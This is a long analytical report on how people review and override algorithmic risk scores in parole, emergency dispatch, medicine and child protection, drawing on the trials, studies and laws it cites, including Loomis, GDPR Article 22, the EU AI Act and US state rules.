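Since 2017, New York's commissioners have had to explain any departure from a COMPAS scale. In many of the explanations that Heller and colleagues found, the commissioners simply cited the crime again. One panel set aside low scores partly because the applicant seemed to have an "inflated opinion" of themselves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi class this sort of impression as noise, and it gives the applicant little idea of what to do before the next hearing.

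The 85 percent figure should be read with caution, because the sample contains only refusals and came from an organisation that helps people prepare for parole. It is the share of refused applicants in the sample who had low risk scores, so it does not show how often the board refuses low-risk applicants. If 85 percent of everyone serving life had low scores, a board that ignored the scores would produce the same figure, and a board that gave them some weight might too. To measure how much the scores influence decisions, a researcher would also need transcripts of successful hearings.

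The board granted parole to white applicants more often than to Black and Hispanic applicants in every year from 2012 to 2018. Based on Laqueur and Copus's counts for 2012 to 2015, it granted parole in about 22 percent of decisions for white men, 19 percent for Hispanic men and 18 percent for Black men. These raw gaps do not show that overrides caused them, because the groups may have had different scores, crimes or prison records. But Laqueur and Copus show that if the board had chosen by risk, it could have released equal shares of each group while releasing almost as many people overall, with no rise in arrests.

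### Alabama's disappearing overrides

Alabama's parole board scores each applicant under its own guidelines, which recommend granting or denying parole but are not binding. In 2024 the guidelines favoured release in 81 percent of cases and the board granted it in 26 percent, according to Wakeley (2025) in *Alabama’s parole system is still broken*, a paper for the advocacy group Alabama Arise. In April 2025 the board granted parole to 15 percent of applicants and followed the guidelines in 19 percent of cases, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Alabama’s parole grant rate dips to lowest number in 2 years*.

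The board then rewrote the guidelines. Alabama Political Reporter's *Parole Board updates guidelines to refine decision-making process* (2025) lists the board's stated aims as consistency and a better reflection of risk and rehabilitation. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the guidelines suggested release in 13 percent of cases, and the board's decisions matched them 87 percent of the time. The board granted parole in 21 percent of cases, close to the previous year's 23 percent.

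Overrides had almost vanished, but applicants were about as likely to be released as before. The guidelines' suggestions had moved towards the board's existing practice. The new match rate is a poor measure of agreement, because a board that refused everyone would also have matched the guidelines in 87 percent of cases. The board now releases more people than the guidelines suggest, so its overrides on balance help applicants, whereas before the revision they mostly hurt them.

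An analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) suggests that risk still has little influence on parole decisions in Alabama. Holmes (2026), in *Parole applicants' low-risk status has little effect on outcomes*, reported in October 2026 that opposition at a hearing sharply reduced an applicant's chances, while a low-risk rating made little difference. Opponents may attend more often when the crime is most serious, so the crime itself could explain some of the effect of opposition. Official figures for May 2025 also show only a small difference by risk. The board released 24 percent of low-risk applicants that month, compared with 18 percent of applicants overall, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles releases May statistics* (2025).

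Alabama's reviewers have also lacked applicants' own testimony, one of the main sources of information that could justify an override. Supporters and opponents could address the board, but applicants could not attend their own hearings, according to ACLU of Alabama's *Parole Watch Report*. In the 267 hearings the group observed in the summer of 2023, the board refused most applicants from work release centres, whose residents can hold jobs outside prison. Holmes notes that the state still barred applicants from speaking for themselves. The Legislature voted in 2026 to let applicants take part by video and to make the board consider their risk of reoffending and their achievements in prison, according to News From The States' *Criminal justice groups praise Alabama Legislature’s parole reforms*.

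In May 2025 the board released 25 percent of white applicants and 10 percent of Black applicants. In June 2026 the rates were 27 and 20 percent. But the board heard only 128 cases that month, and four more grants to Black applicants would have nearly closed the gap. As in New York, the published rates do not compare people with the same score or recommendation.

### Louisiana's binding score

A 2024 Louisiana law made a risk score binding. Prisoners can have a parole hearing only if a computerised tool called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) rates them low risk. According to the news organisation ProPublica, no other state uses risk scores to exclude people from parole automatically. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, though some of them would not qualify for parole anyway.

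The rule is much less generous than automatic release before trial, because a prisoner with a low score only gets a hearing, where he must still persuade every member of the panel. Prisoners with low scores therefore still have to wait for a human review, and all other prisoners can no longer get one.

Verite News reports that parole hearings fell from 1,785 in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 to 714 in the two years after. The number of people paroled fell from 858 to 185, so the share of hearings that ended in parole dropped from about 48 to 26 percent. TIGER can directly explain only the fall in hearings, since people with higher scores never reach the board. If anything, removing them should have raised the share of hearings that ended in parole.

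Several other changes came at about the same time. The law required every panel to be unanimous, where a majority had been enough for some applicants. That alone could have a large effect. If three members each favoured release 60 percent of the time, independently, a majority would agree in 65 percent of cases and all three in only 22 percent. Real members agree more often because they see the same file, but the rule must still have blocked some releases. Applicants also needed three years without a disciplinary offence instead of one, and Landry appointed five of the board's seven members.

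The number of hearings was already falling before the law. ProPublica found that the board's caseload dropped by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023, which also undermines the claim by the law's author that the law would clear a backlog. The board's executive director told Verite News that reforms in 2017 had enlarged the pool of eligible prisoners and that earlier releases had since depleted it, leaving more people with violent or sexual convictions.

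Officials cancelled at least 70 hearings because of TIGER ratings between 1 August and 13 December 2024, or about 16 a month. If 48 percent of those hearings had ended in release, the score's direct effect would be roughly 8 fewer paroles a month, out of a total drop of 26 (from 32 a month in 2023 to 6 after the law took effect). The true effect could be smaller, because riskier applicants were probably less likely to be granted parole, or larger, because high scores would have kept some people from being scheduled for a hearing at all.

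Calvin Alexander's hearing was one of those cancelled. He is 70, nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, and he was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had completed anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing, prison officials wrote to him that his moderate rating made him ineligible. His record included a parole violation from the 1990s for drinking and breaking a curfew, and past violations weigh heavily in the score.

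Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER score and a similar record, but he applied in 2021, when the board could still disagree with the score. The prison warden described his work on his addictions, and a board member asked him whether the instrument might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

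Many people with a moderate risk never reoffend, so Allen's success does not prove that his score was wrong. It also does not show that the board usually judged such cases well. In Louisiana's figures for 2023, the five-year reoffending rate was 22.2 percent for people released on parole and 40.3 percent for those who served their full sentences. Supervision, or differences in who qualified for parole, could explain some of this gap, but the gap is what one would expect if the board had been fairly good at choosing whom to release.

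Human review could have corrected TIGER where a better formula might not, because the tool leaves out most of what a board would want to know about someone after years in prison. Its inputs include past crimes, work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations. The corrections department and Louisiana State University developed it to decide which prisoners needed counselling or training, but it does not record whether the counselling worked. A prisoner cannot lower his score through good behaviour, and the board can no longer set the score aside. If heavier policing has given Black prisoners longer drug records, as Stevenson told ProPublica, the rule makes that difference affect eligibility, and nobody is in a position to notice.

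The state can still waive the requirement. In August 2025 the board held hearings for prisoners facing deportation and, ProPublica reports, did not have to apply the low-risk rule to them. Officials can no longer observe how other prisoners with moderate scores would behave on parole. They will find out whether the scores were too harsh only after those prisoners are released some other way, which for Alexander means at the end of his sentence, in five years.

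## Emergency calls, medicine and child protection

The few minutes a reviewer spends on a score add little to the delay in bail and parole, where people mostly wait for a hearing, but they can be the whole delay in an emergency call. When someone's heart stops at home, chest compressions from a bystander can make the biggest difference to survival, and a caller may not start them until a dispatcher recognises the cardiac arrest and explains what to do.

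### Software that listens for cardiac arrest

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen, where nurses and paramedics answer about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Software listened to the calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it, or accept it and immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor.

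The main analysis covers 654 calls in which the software suspected an arrest and a national registry later confirmed one:

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to the software's alert | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Average time to the dispatcher's recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
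| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds later. Those who were not shown the alert recognised the arrest 22 seconds after it would have appeared. The software was faster than the dispatchers, but callers did not benefit from its speed.

A fast alert saves time only if the dispatcher acts on it before independently reaching the same conclusion. Suppose the software gives an alert after 80 seconds, and a dispatcher asking the usual questions about breathing would recognise the cardiac arrest after 100. If the dispatcher responds to the alert by finishing those questions, recognition still takes 100 seconds. To save those 20 seconds, the dispatcher must trust the alert without checking it. This probably explains the Copenhagen result, but the trial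 did not test it. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and say in hindsight that they should have given the dispatchers more training.

The dispatchers had a good reason to check, because about 82 percent of the alerts were false. If they had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more full cardiac arrest responses to people who did not need one. This works out to 28 needless responses for each additional arrest recognised, and a 2.7 percent increase in ambulances sent with lights and sirens. Many people would accept that trade, though an ambulance on a needless trip is unavailable to someone else. Researchers in Copenhagen can count both kinds of error because the registry records who had a cardiac arrest whatever the dispatcher decided, whereas a bail court cannot count its errors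 among the people it jails.

The trial could have missed a modest benefit. Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0 percent of arrests and dispatchers 77.5 percent. But the trial included only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5 percent of these. Even if dispatchers had acted on every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference the researchers had used to plan the sample size. The 2.6-point difference has a roughly calculated margin of error of about 4 points either way. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts to recognise more arrests without them.

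The trial also could not show whether the software made dispatchers less vigilant when it gave no alert, because those calls were not part of the randomised comparison. The software missed about 165 cardiac arrests, and a dispatcher who had come to rely on it might take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient was not in arrest.

Later research has mostly tested software on past calls. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published since 2021, only two of them randomised trials. In one of the non-randomised studies, software recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. The difference is close to the one in Copenhagen, and both are potential rather than actual savings. Another study in the review found that a system already in use often missed arrests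 when callers described symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or faced a language barrier. These problems would probably mislead a dispatcher too, so human review may offer the least protection in these calls.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the second randomised trial, which studied two Swedish regions at times when several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. In half of these situations, chosen at random, a tool marked the patient with the highest risk score. The dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and decided where to send the ambulance.

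The first ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs in 68.3 percent of situations with the tool and 62.5 percent without it, counting ties as correct. The difference is about one situation in 17 and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The researchers stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because one researcher needed the study for a doctoral thesis. Lee, Kim and Chang rate this trial at high risk of bias and say the Copenhagen trial raises some concerns.

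Dispatchers also left out cases where distance or conditions at the scene, such as a patient lying in the cold, should determine who went first. This made the comparison of medical risk cleaner, but it removed many of the cases where a person's outside knowledge would be most useful. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well dispatchers override the tool when they have a practical reason to.

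The Swedish tool may have had more effect than the Copenhagen alerts because its advice was easier to follow. One patient had to go first anyway, so accepting the suggestion required no extra ambulance. The dispatcher and nurses were already going to discuss the choice, so the tool did not add a review step. Neither trial tested these explanations.

### Reordering a queue and approving a result in medicine

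Hospitals face the same choice between two uses of AI, which affect waiting times differently. Software can move a worrying scan to the front of a doctor's queue, or it can produce a finding that a doctor must approve before treatment begins.

Reordering makes some patients wait less and others wait more. Suppose ten scans are in a queue, one of them shows bleeding in the brain, and a doctor takes six minutes to read each. In random order, the scan with the bleed waits 27 minutes on average. If the software flags only that scan, it has no wait. If the software also flags four healthy scans, the scan with the bleed waits 12 minutes on average. If the software flags those four but misses the bleed, that average rises to 39 minutes. The average wait across all ten patients is 27 minutes in every case. A hospital that measured waits only for correctly flagged patients would overestimate the benefit.

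When a doctor must approve the software's finding, the software can save time only by shortening the doctor's reading. Suppose checking a finding takes three minutes, but the doctor doubts 30 percent of findings and then spends another six minutes reading the scan from scratch. The average is 4.8 minutes, compared with six without the software. If the doctor doubts half of the findings, the software saves no time. Reading the scan before seeing the software's answer would protect the doctor's independence, as making a prediction first did in Green and Chen's bail experiment, but it would use up the time the software was meant to save.

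Faster reading also does not guarantee faster treatment. If the surgical team needs 40 minutes to prepare and can start preparing only after the doctor approves the finding, reading two minutes faster brings surgery forward by two minutes. If the team is busy with another patient, surgery may not start any sooner. A clinical trial therefore needs to measure accuracy and time to treatment as well as reading time.

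Good detection does not necessarily help patients either. Blomberg and colleagues compare their result with INFANT, a randomised trial, published in 2017, of software that interpreted babies' heart rates during labour. The trial found no evidence that the software reduced the risk of poor outcomes. As in Copenhagen, any benefit depended on what clinicians did with the software's output.

### Allegheny County's child protection hotline

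Child protection workers usually have more time than a dispatcher, but they also decide quickly with incomplete information. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline workers receive reports that a child may be at risk. State law requires the county to investigate certain reports of abuse. For other reports, mostly about neglect, the county decides whether to investigate, or "screen in", the family.

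Child protection workers in Allegheny County have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. A caseworker gathers information, recommends whether to investigate, and then runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. A supervisor makes the final decision. The first version used county records to predict whether a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the child again if it did not. Workers saw the highest score for any child in the report. A foster care score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" flag, which a supervisor could still override.

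For more than a year, a software fault gave some families the wrong score because database queries returned zeros for parts of their history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers saw and what the workers did.

Workers screened in 66 percent of all cases with a mandatory flag, but 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. They handled errors better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. When the true score called for a mandatory flag, they were about as likely to screen in the family whatever the displayed score.

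Outcomes support these decisions. Among screened-in cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. The investigators did not see the scores, so the tool could not have influenced them directly.

Workers may not have noticed the fault. The correct score summarised records that they could look up themselves, so a worker who read the records and paid little attention to the tool would produce a similar pattern. "Wrong" here also means different from the score the tool should have calculated, which might itself have been a poor guide to the child's risk. Workers still screened in more than half of the mistakenly flagged cases. The episode is good evidence that they did not follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they can detect errors in it.

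### How overrides changed the racial gap

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. That policy would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the decisions of workers using the tool was 9 points.

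The county then sent the researchers corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations. The last row of this table uses their counts to add a stricter policy:

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
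| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Tool alone, mandatory flags only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The corrected figures confirm that overrides narrowed the gap. The policy based on mandatory flags has a larger gap than the workers' decisions, even though it would have led to far fewer children being investigated. The policy based on scores of 15 or more also has a larger gap, but it would have led to more children being investigated, which could explain part of the difference.

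The first two rows show that the gap in the workers' decisions was almost the same before they had the tool, so they mostly kept the tool from widening it. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges' overrides widened the racial gap.

Workers narrowed the gap by disagreeing with the tool in both directions. In the original data, they declined to investigate about 31 percent of the Black children and 35 percent of the white children whom the tool alone would have screened in. They also investigated about 45 percent of the Black children and 40 percent of the white children whom it would have screened out. These rates are fairly similar for the two groups, and the gap narrowed mainly because the tool gave high scores to a larger share of Black children, so workers had more chances to reject a recommendation to investigate them.

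A smaller gap is not necessarily better for children. If Black children in these reports faced more danger on average, equal rates of investigation could leave some of them without help. Knowing whether the tool or the workers were more accurate would help settle this, but the evidence is fragile. The tool alone was right more often than the workers in the original data (51.0 percent against 46.5) but less often in the corrected data (48.4 against 50.4). Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which is more accurate. The measure counts a decision to investigate as right if the child later enters foster care or someone soon reports the child again, and the investigation itself can affect both.

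Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, examine whether workers with the tool treated families more equally than workers without it. Using reports from 2010 to 2019, they estimate that the tool reduced the screening gap between Black and white families by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11. Among families with the same score, it cut the gap by about half. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool.

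The gap narrowed most, by 6 points, among families with the highest scores, for whom investigation was usually the default and an override needed a supervisor's approval. That reduction lasted, while the gap across all scores dropped when the tool was introduced and then partly returned. These results complicate the case for human discretion, because workers' overrides made decisions more equal than the tool alone would have, but a rule that made some overrides harder seems to have made decisions more equal than they were when workers decided without the tool.

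Rittenhouse and colleagues also found some evidence that this did not harm children. The share of reports that workers screened out and that led to foster care within six months fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black families and from 1.5 to 1.2 percent for white families. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common in both groups. These are comparisons over time, so something else may have contributed.

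### A randomised trial with hospital records

The best evidence about children's safety comes from a different county, where Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial of a similar tool with a sample of 4,681, reported in *Better Together?*. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. For a random set of families, they could also look up the tool's score, and they did so in at least 73 percent of those decisions.

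Children in the group with the tool had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury, although teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. Hospital records are a much better measure than later child protection decisions because they come from outside the agency. Teams with the tool investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. They did not do this by investigating more high-scoring children, which suggests that the score helped them use other information.

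Teams with the tool also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, with no clear increase in harm. But only 4 percent of the children in the sample were Black, so this finding is less certain than the overall result.

As in Dane County, people made every decision in both groups, because the law and practical constraints ruled out testing the algorithm alone. Grimon and Mills simulated its decisions instead, and found that workers with the tool probably did better than the algorithm on both safety and equality.

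The trial also gives some idea of the delay. Workers decide in minutes, but most reports wait for a team that meets the next weekday morning, so one that arrives on a Friday evening may wait until Monday. Courts that sit at fixed times have the same problem. Grimon and Mills cite a separate trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues in which a similar tool slightly reduced the time teams spent in discussion, but shorter discussions do little to reduce the total delay when a report has to wait all weekend for the meeting.

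### What these workers had that many judges lacked

In the mid-Atlantic bail study, only one judge in ten improved on the algorithm. Several features of child protection might explain why its workers seem to have done better, but no study has tested them directly by giving a feature to some workers and withholding it from others:

| Possible advantage | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Information outside the score | Indirect support |
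| Shared decisions | Indirect support |
| Feedback on outcomes | Evidence against |
| Different incentives | Untested |
| Experience from before the tool | Indirect support |

The information explanation is the most convincing. Allegheny's workers could read the original county records and knew what the caller had alleged, which they said the score did not properly take into account. Cheng and colleagues watched one caseworker who wanted to screen out a report with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so visiting the family would do no good. Some workers also allowed for the possibility that people report Black families too readily. In the other county, Grimon and Mills analysed notes from team discussions and found that the tool seemed to draw attention to facts it did not use, such as recent changes in the family. The better bail judges also made good use of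 facts outside the score.

Discussion may help because colleagues can challenge a mistake or a prejudice. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equality more in larger teams, but workers were not randomly assigned to teams, so larger teams may have differed in other ways. Parole boards also decide in groups, and New York's board still refused parole to many people with low risk scores, so group decision-making alone is not enough.

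Feedback is a weak explanation because, as Rittenhouse and colleagues report, Allegheny's hotline workers did not learn what happened to families after their recommendations. Workers could see earlier investigations when someone reported the same family again, but this left out families who were not reported again, many of whom workers were probably right to leave alone.

The incentives are harder to compare. A hotline worker who leaves a child in danger may face public blame, as a judge may after a mistaken release. But the agency can investigate only a limited number of reports. The share Allegheny investigated stayed at about 45 percent after it adopted the tool, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to this limit. A worker who investigates every doubtful case will soon leave no capacity for more serious ones. Judges have no fixed daily quota for setting money bail, although a full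 jail may create similar pressure.

The results in Allegheny could be hard to repeat because the workers in the early studies had learned to assess reports before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of hotline screening, found that less-experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made decisions without the tool. Senior workers also screened in far more families with similar scores, so the groups differed in more than how closely they followed the scores, and following a score more closely is not always worse. But if the ability to question a score comes from having worked without one, an agency will lose that ability as those workers leave, unless it trains new staff to assess some cases before they see the score.

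## Legal duties to review and ways to limit their costs

Some reviewers improve on a tool's recommendations and others make them worse, but most laws on the subject require a person's involvement regardless of which kind of reviewer a court or agency has.

### What the rules require

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS scores. He argued that he could not check a secret formula, that the scores described groups rather than him, and that they took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Loomis had seen his scores and 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, so he could challenge errors in them even though he could not see how COMPAS weighed the answers.

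The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and required them to name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must carry written cautions, including that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the ruling but wrote separately that judges must also explain on the record how they reasoned about the tool.

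The cautions concern bias in the scores, not in how judges use them, and they may do little about either. In the online experiment described earlier, a warning modelled on the court's did not significantly change people's predictions.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The law allows exceptions, for example when the person consents, but that person can then ask for a human to intervene. The organisation normally has a month to respond.

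The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an organisation could have an employee approve every output unread. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so an employee's signature at the lender does not necessarily take the process outside Article 22. A parallel directive for criminal law enforcement restricts solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. That wording probably makes automatic release easier to justify than automatic detention.

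Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires companies to design any high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The article does not mention reviewers who follow a tool for one group and ignore it for another, and it sets no time limit for review.

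Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers who consider the second check disproportionate can exempt police and border authorities from it.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems for law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For systems already in use by public authorities, the deadline is 2 August 2030.

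The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires an official to make every decision about pretrial release, sentencing and parole, and forbids any such decision without "the involvement of a human decision-maker". It does not define "involvement". An earlier draft from the Virginia General Assembly required a qualified person to review and approve a tool's output before anyone used it, but the final law omits this requirement. The sponsor, Cliff Hayes, said in WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) that he aimed to prevent over-reliance on tools that can be biased and opaque.

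The law would have changed little about the sentencing tool that Stevenson and Doleac studied, because Virginia's judges already made every final decision. Those judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than white defendants with the same score. But the law would probably stop Virginia from copying Kentucky's release of low-risk arrestees without a judge, unless a court counted an officer applying a fixed rule as a human decision-maker.

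Colorado and California have new rules, mainly for businesses, that are due to apply from 1 January 2027. Colorado's law could start later because the AI company xAI has challenged it in court, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law provides for review after the decision. Someone who receives an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", and must receive a plain description of the tool's role within 30 days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

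Colorado's law requires businesses to provide human review only where it is commercially reasonable, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce this requirement, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the law also drops a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the 2024 act it replaces would have imposed.

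California's rules require notice, a chance to opt out and access to information about the tool (Mayer Brown, 2026). They apply only when a business uses a tool to decide without human involvement. The test for involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The state privacy agency's earlier *Draft Text of Regulations* (CPPA, 2024) also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. Under the final version, a business that adds a reviewer who meets the test no longer has to offer the opt-out, even if the reviewer's decisions are no better than the tool's.

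None of these rules sets a deadline for a judge to review a bail recommendation or requires a court to check whether its judges treat people with the same score alike. The deadlines that exist, such as New Jersey's 48 hours, come from the law on first appearances.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies wrongly assume people can provide the oversight required. Green, who also ran the bail experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

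One argument against requiring human review is that people cannot reliably catch a tool's errors, so the requirement makes flawed tools look safe without making them safer. The agency that chose the tool and the company that built it can also blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

Green cites a wide range of evidence that people are poor overseers. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. In other studies, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors. Judges, law students and lay people all gave risk more weight in simulated cases after seeing a risk score. This suggests that a judge would struggle to meet the requirement in *Loomis* to keep the score out of the decision to imprison. Agencies also tend to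 adopt tools because the tools predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to check the tools.

Later research supports a weaker version of this claim. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues made decisions worse by overriding the algorithm, but some improved on it. The social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial probably improved on theirs too. Much of the laboratory evidence comes from people who had no information that the tool lacked. A reviewer who predicts less accurately than a tool overall can still improve its decisions by recognising the few cases where they have important information that it lacks. Lawmakers therefore cannot assume that review helps, but the evidence does not show that it always fails.

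The claim that review makes flawed tools look safe fits *Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court discussed a 2007 study that found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among California's prisoners. A 2010 study was more favourable, although the scale for violence fell short of the usual standard, and nobody had validated the tool in Wisconsin. The court let judges keep using COMPAS, with cautions, but Green argues that it should instead have examined the tool more closely. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* finds that models like COMPAS amplify the racial bias already in their data.

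Green also calls the ruling contradictory. The court approved Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score, but a score that never changes a sentence has no use. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the court allowed judges to consider scores when they set conditions of supervision or divert low-risk people from prison, which would change some outcomes. But diverting someone from prison is also a decision about whether to imprison them, which the court said the scores may not determine, so its instructions to judges are still confusing.

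It is harder to show that officials would have rejected these tools if they had been unable to promise human review. Louisiana's legislature made a parole score binding even though no reviewer could set it aside. In Pennsylvania, years of public criticism led officials to change a sentencing tool even though judges kept full discretion. California's rule better supports Green's argument because it gives businesses a direct incentive to add a reviewer. According to the National Law Review, organisations can avoid the rule's burdens if a human is sufficiently involved.

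Green describes a case in Detroit in which police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers who investigated, although the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Reviewers can also shift blame away from themselves, as New York judges did when they told people in court that the law forced them to release defendants. In both examples, dividing a decision between a person and a rule made it easier to shift blame from one to the other.

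### Oversight of the institution

Green does not propose removing reviewers. Instead, an agency would have to publish a justification before adopting a tool for important decisions. The law would ban some uses outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
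|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy tool | People decide, with the tool only if research shows a benefit | People decide without the tool |
| Trustworthy tool | The tool mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with the tool only if research shows a benefit |

The agency would also need evidence that people could oversee the tool. It would test lay people working with the tool first and then practitioners, and after adoption it would track overrides, including any racial differences in them. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the tool. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

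This would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the tool, and might have exposed some of the field's problems early. Tests with judges could have shown Pennsylvania that its box gave them almost no information. But tests on lay people may not predict how professionals with a full file would decide, and before a bail court adopts a tool, it has no way to learn how the people it detains would have behaved if released. Approval by elected officials is also a limited safeguard, since Louisiana's legislature voted for the state's binding score.

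The proposal also defaults to unaided human judgment when evidence is lacking, without requiring the same proof that people decide well on their own. Studies of bail judges in New York City found large, systematic mistakes. A small trial might fail to detect a real benefit, and the court would then keep a worse system. Green gives accuracy and fairness as common measures of improvement, so an agency following the proposal would need to add waiting time as another measure.

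### What individual review can give a person

Statistical studies of overrides leave out some of the best reasons for human review, such as giving the affected person a hearing. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), which Loomis relied on, the US Supreme Court threw out a death sentence that a judge had imposed partly because of a report the defence could not see in full. The affected person is often the only one who knows that a record is wrong, and has the most reason to say so. A hearing also shows respect for someone whose liberty is at stake, even if it does not change the result.

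People cannot effectively challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Reasons also help outsiders see when a reviewer is deciding badly. New York's parole commissioners had to explain why they set aside low scores, which allowed Heller and colleagues to criticise them for citing an "inflated opinion".

A reviewer can also correct errors that no designer expected. The Wisconsin Supreme Court quotes the state's corrections department as saying that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence. A reviewer can quickly notice that they have no such offence on their record. A parole board could have considered the age and disabilities of Calvin Alexander, whom Louisiana's score barred from a hearing.

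The corrections department expects staff to disagree with the score in about 10 percent of cases. This figure is a poor target because the value of overriding the score depends on which cases staff choose.

Finally, someone has to answer for the decision. A defendant can ask a higher court to overturn a judge's decision, and voters or a disciplinary body can sometimes remove the judge. People can replace a formula too, but its designers usually don't hear about the cases in which it failed.

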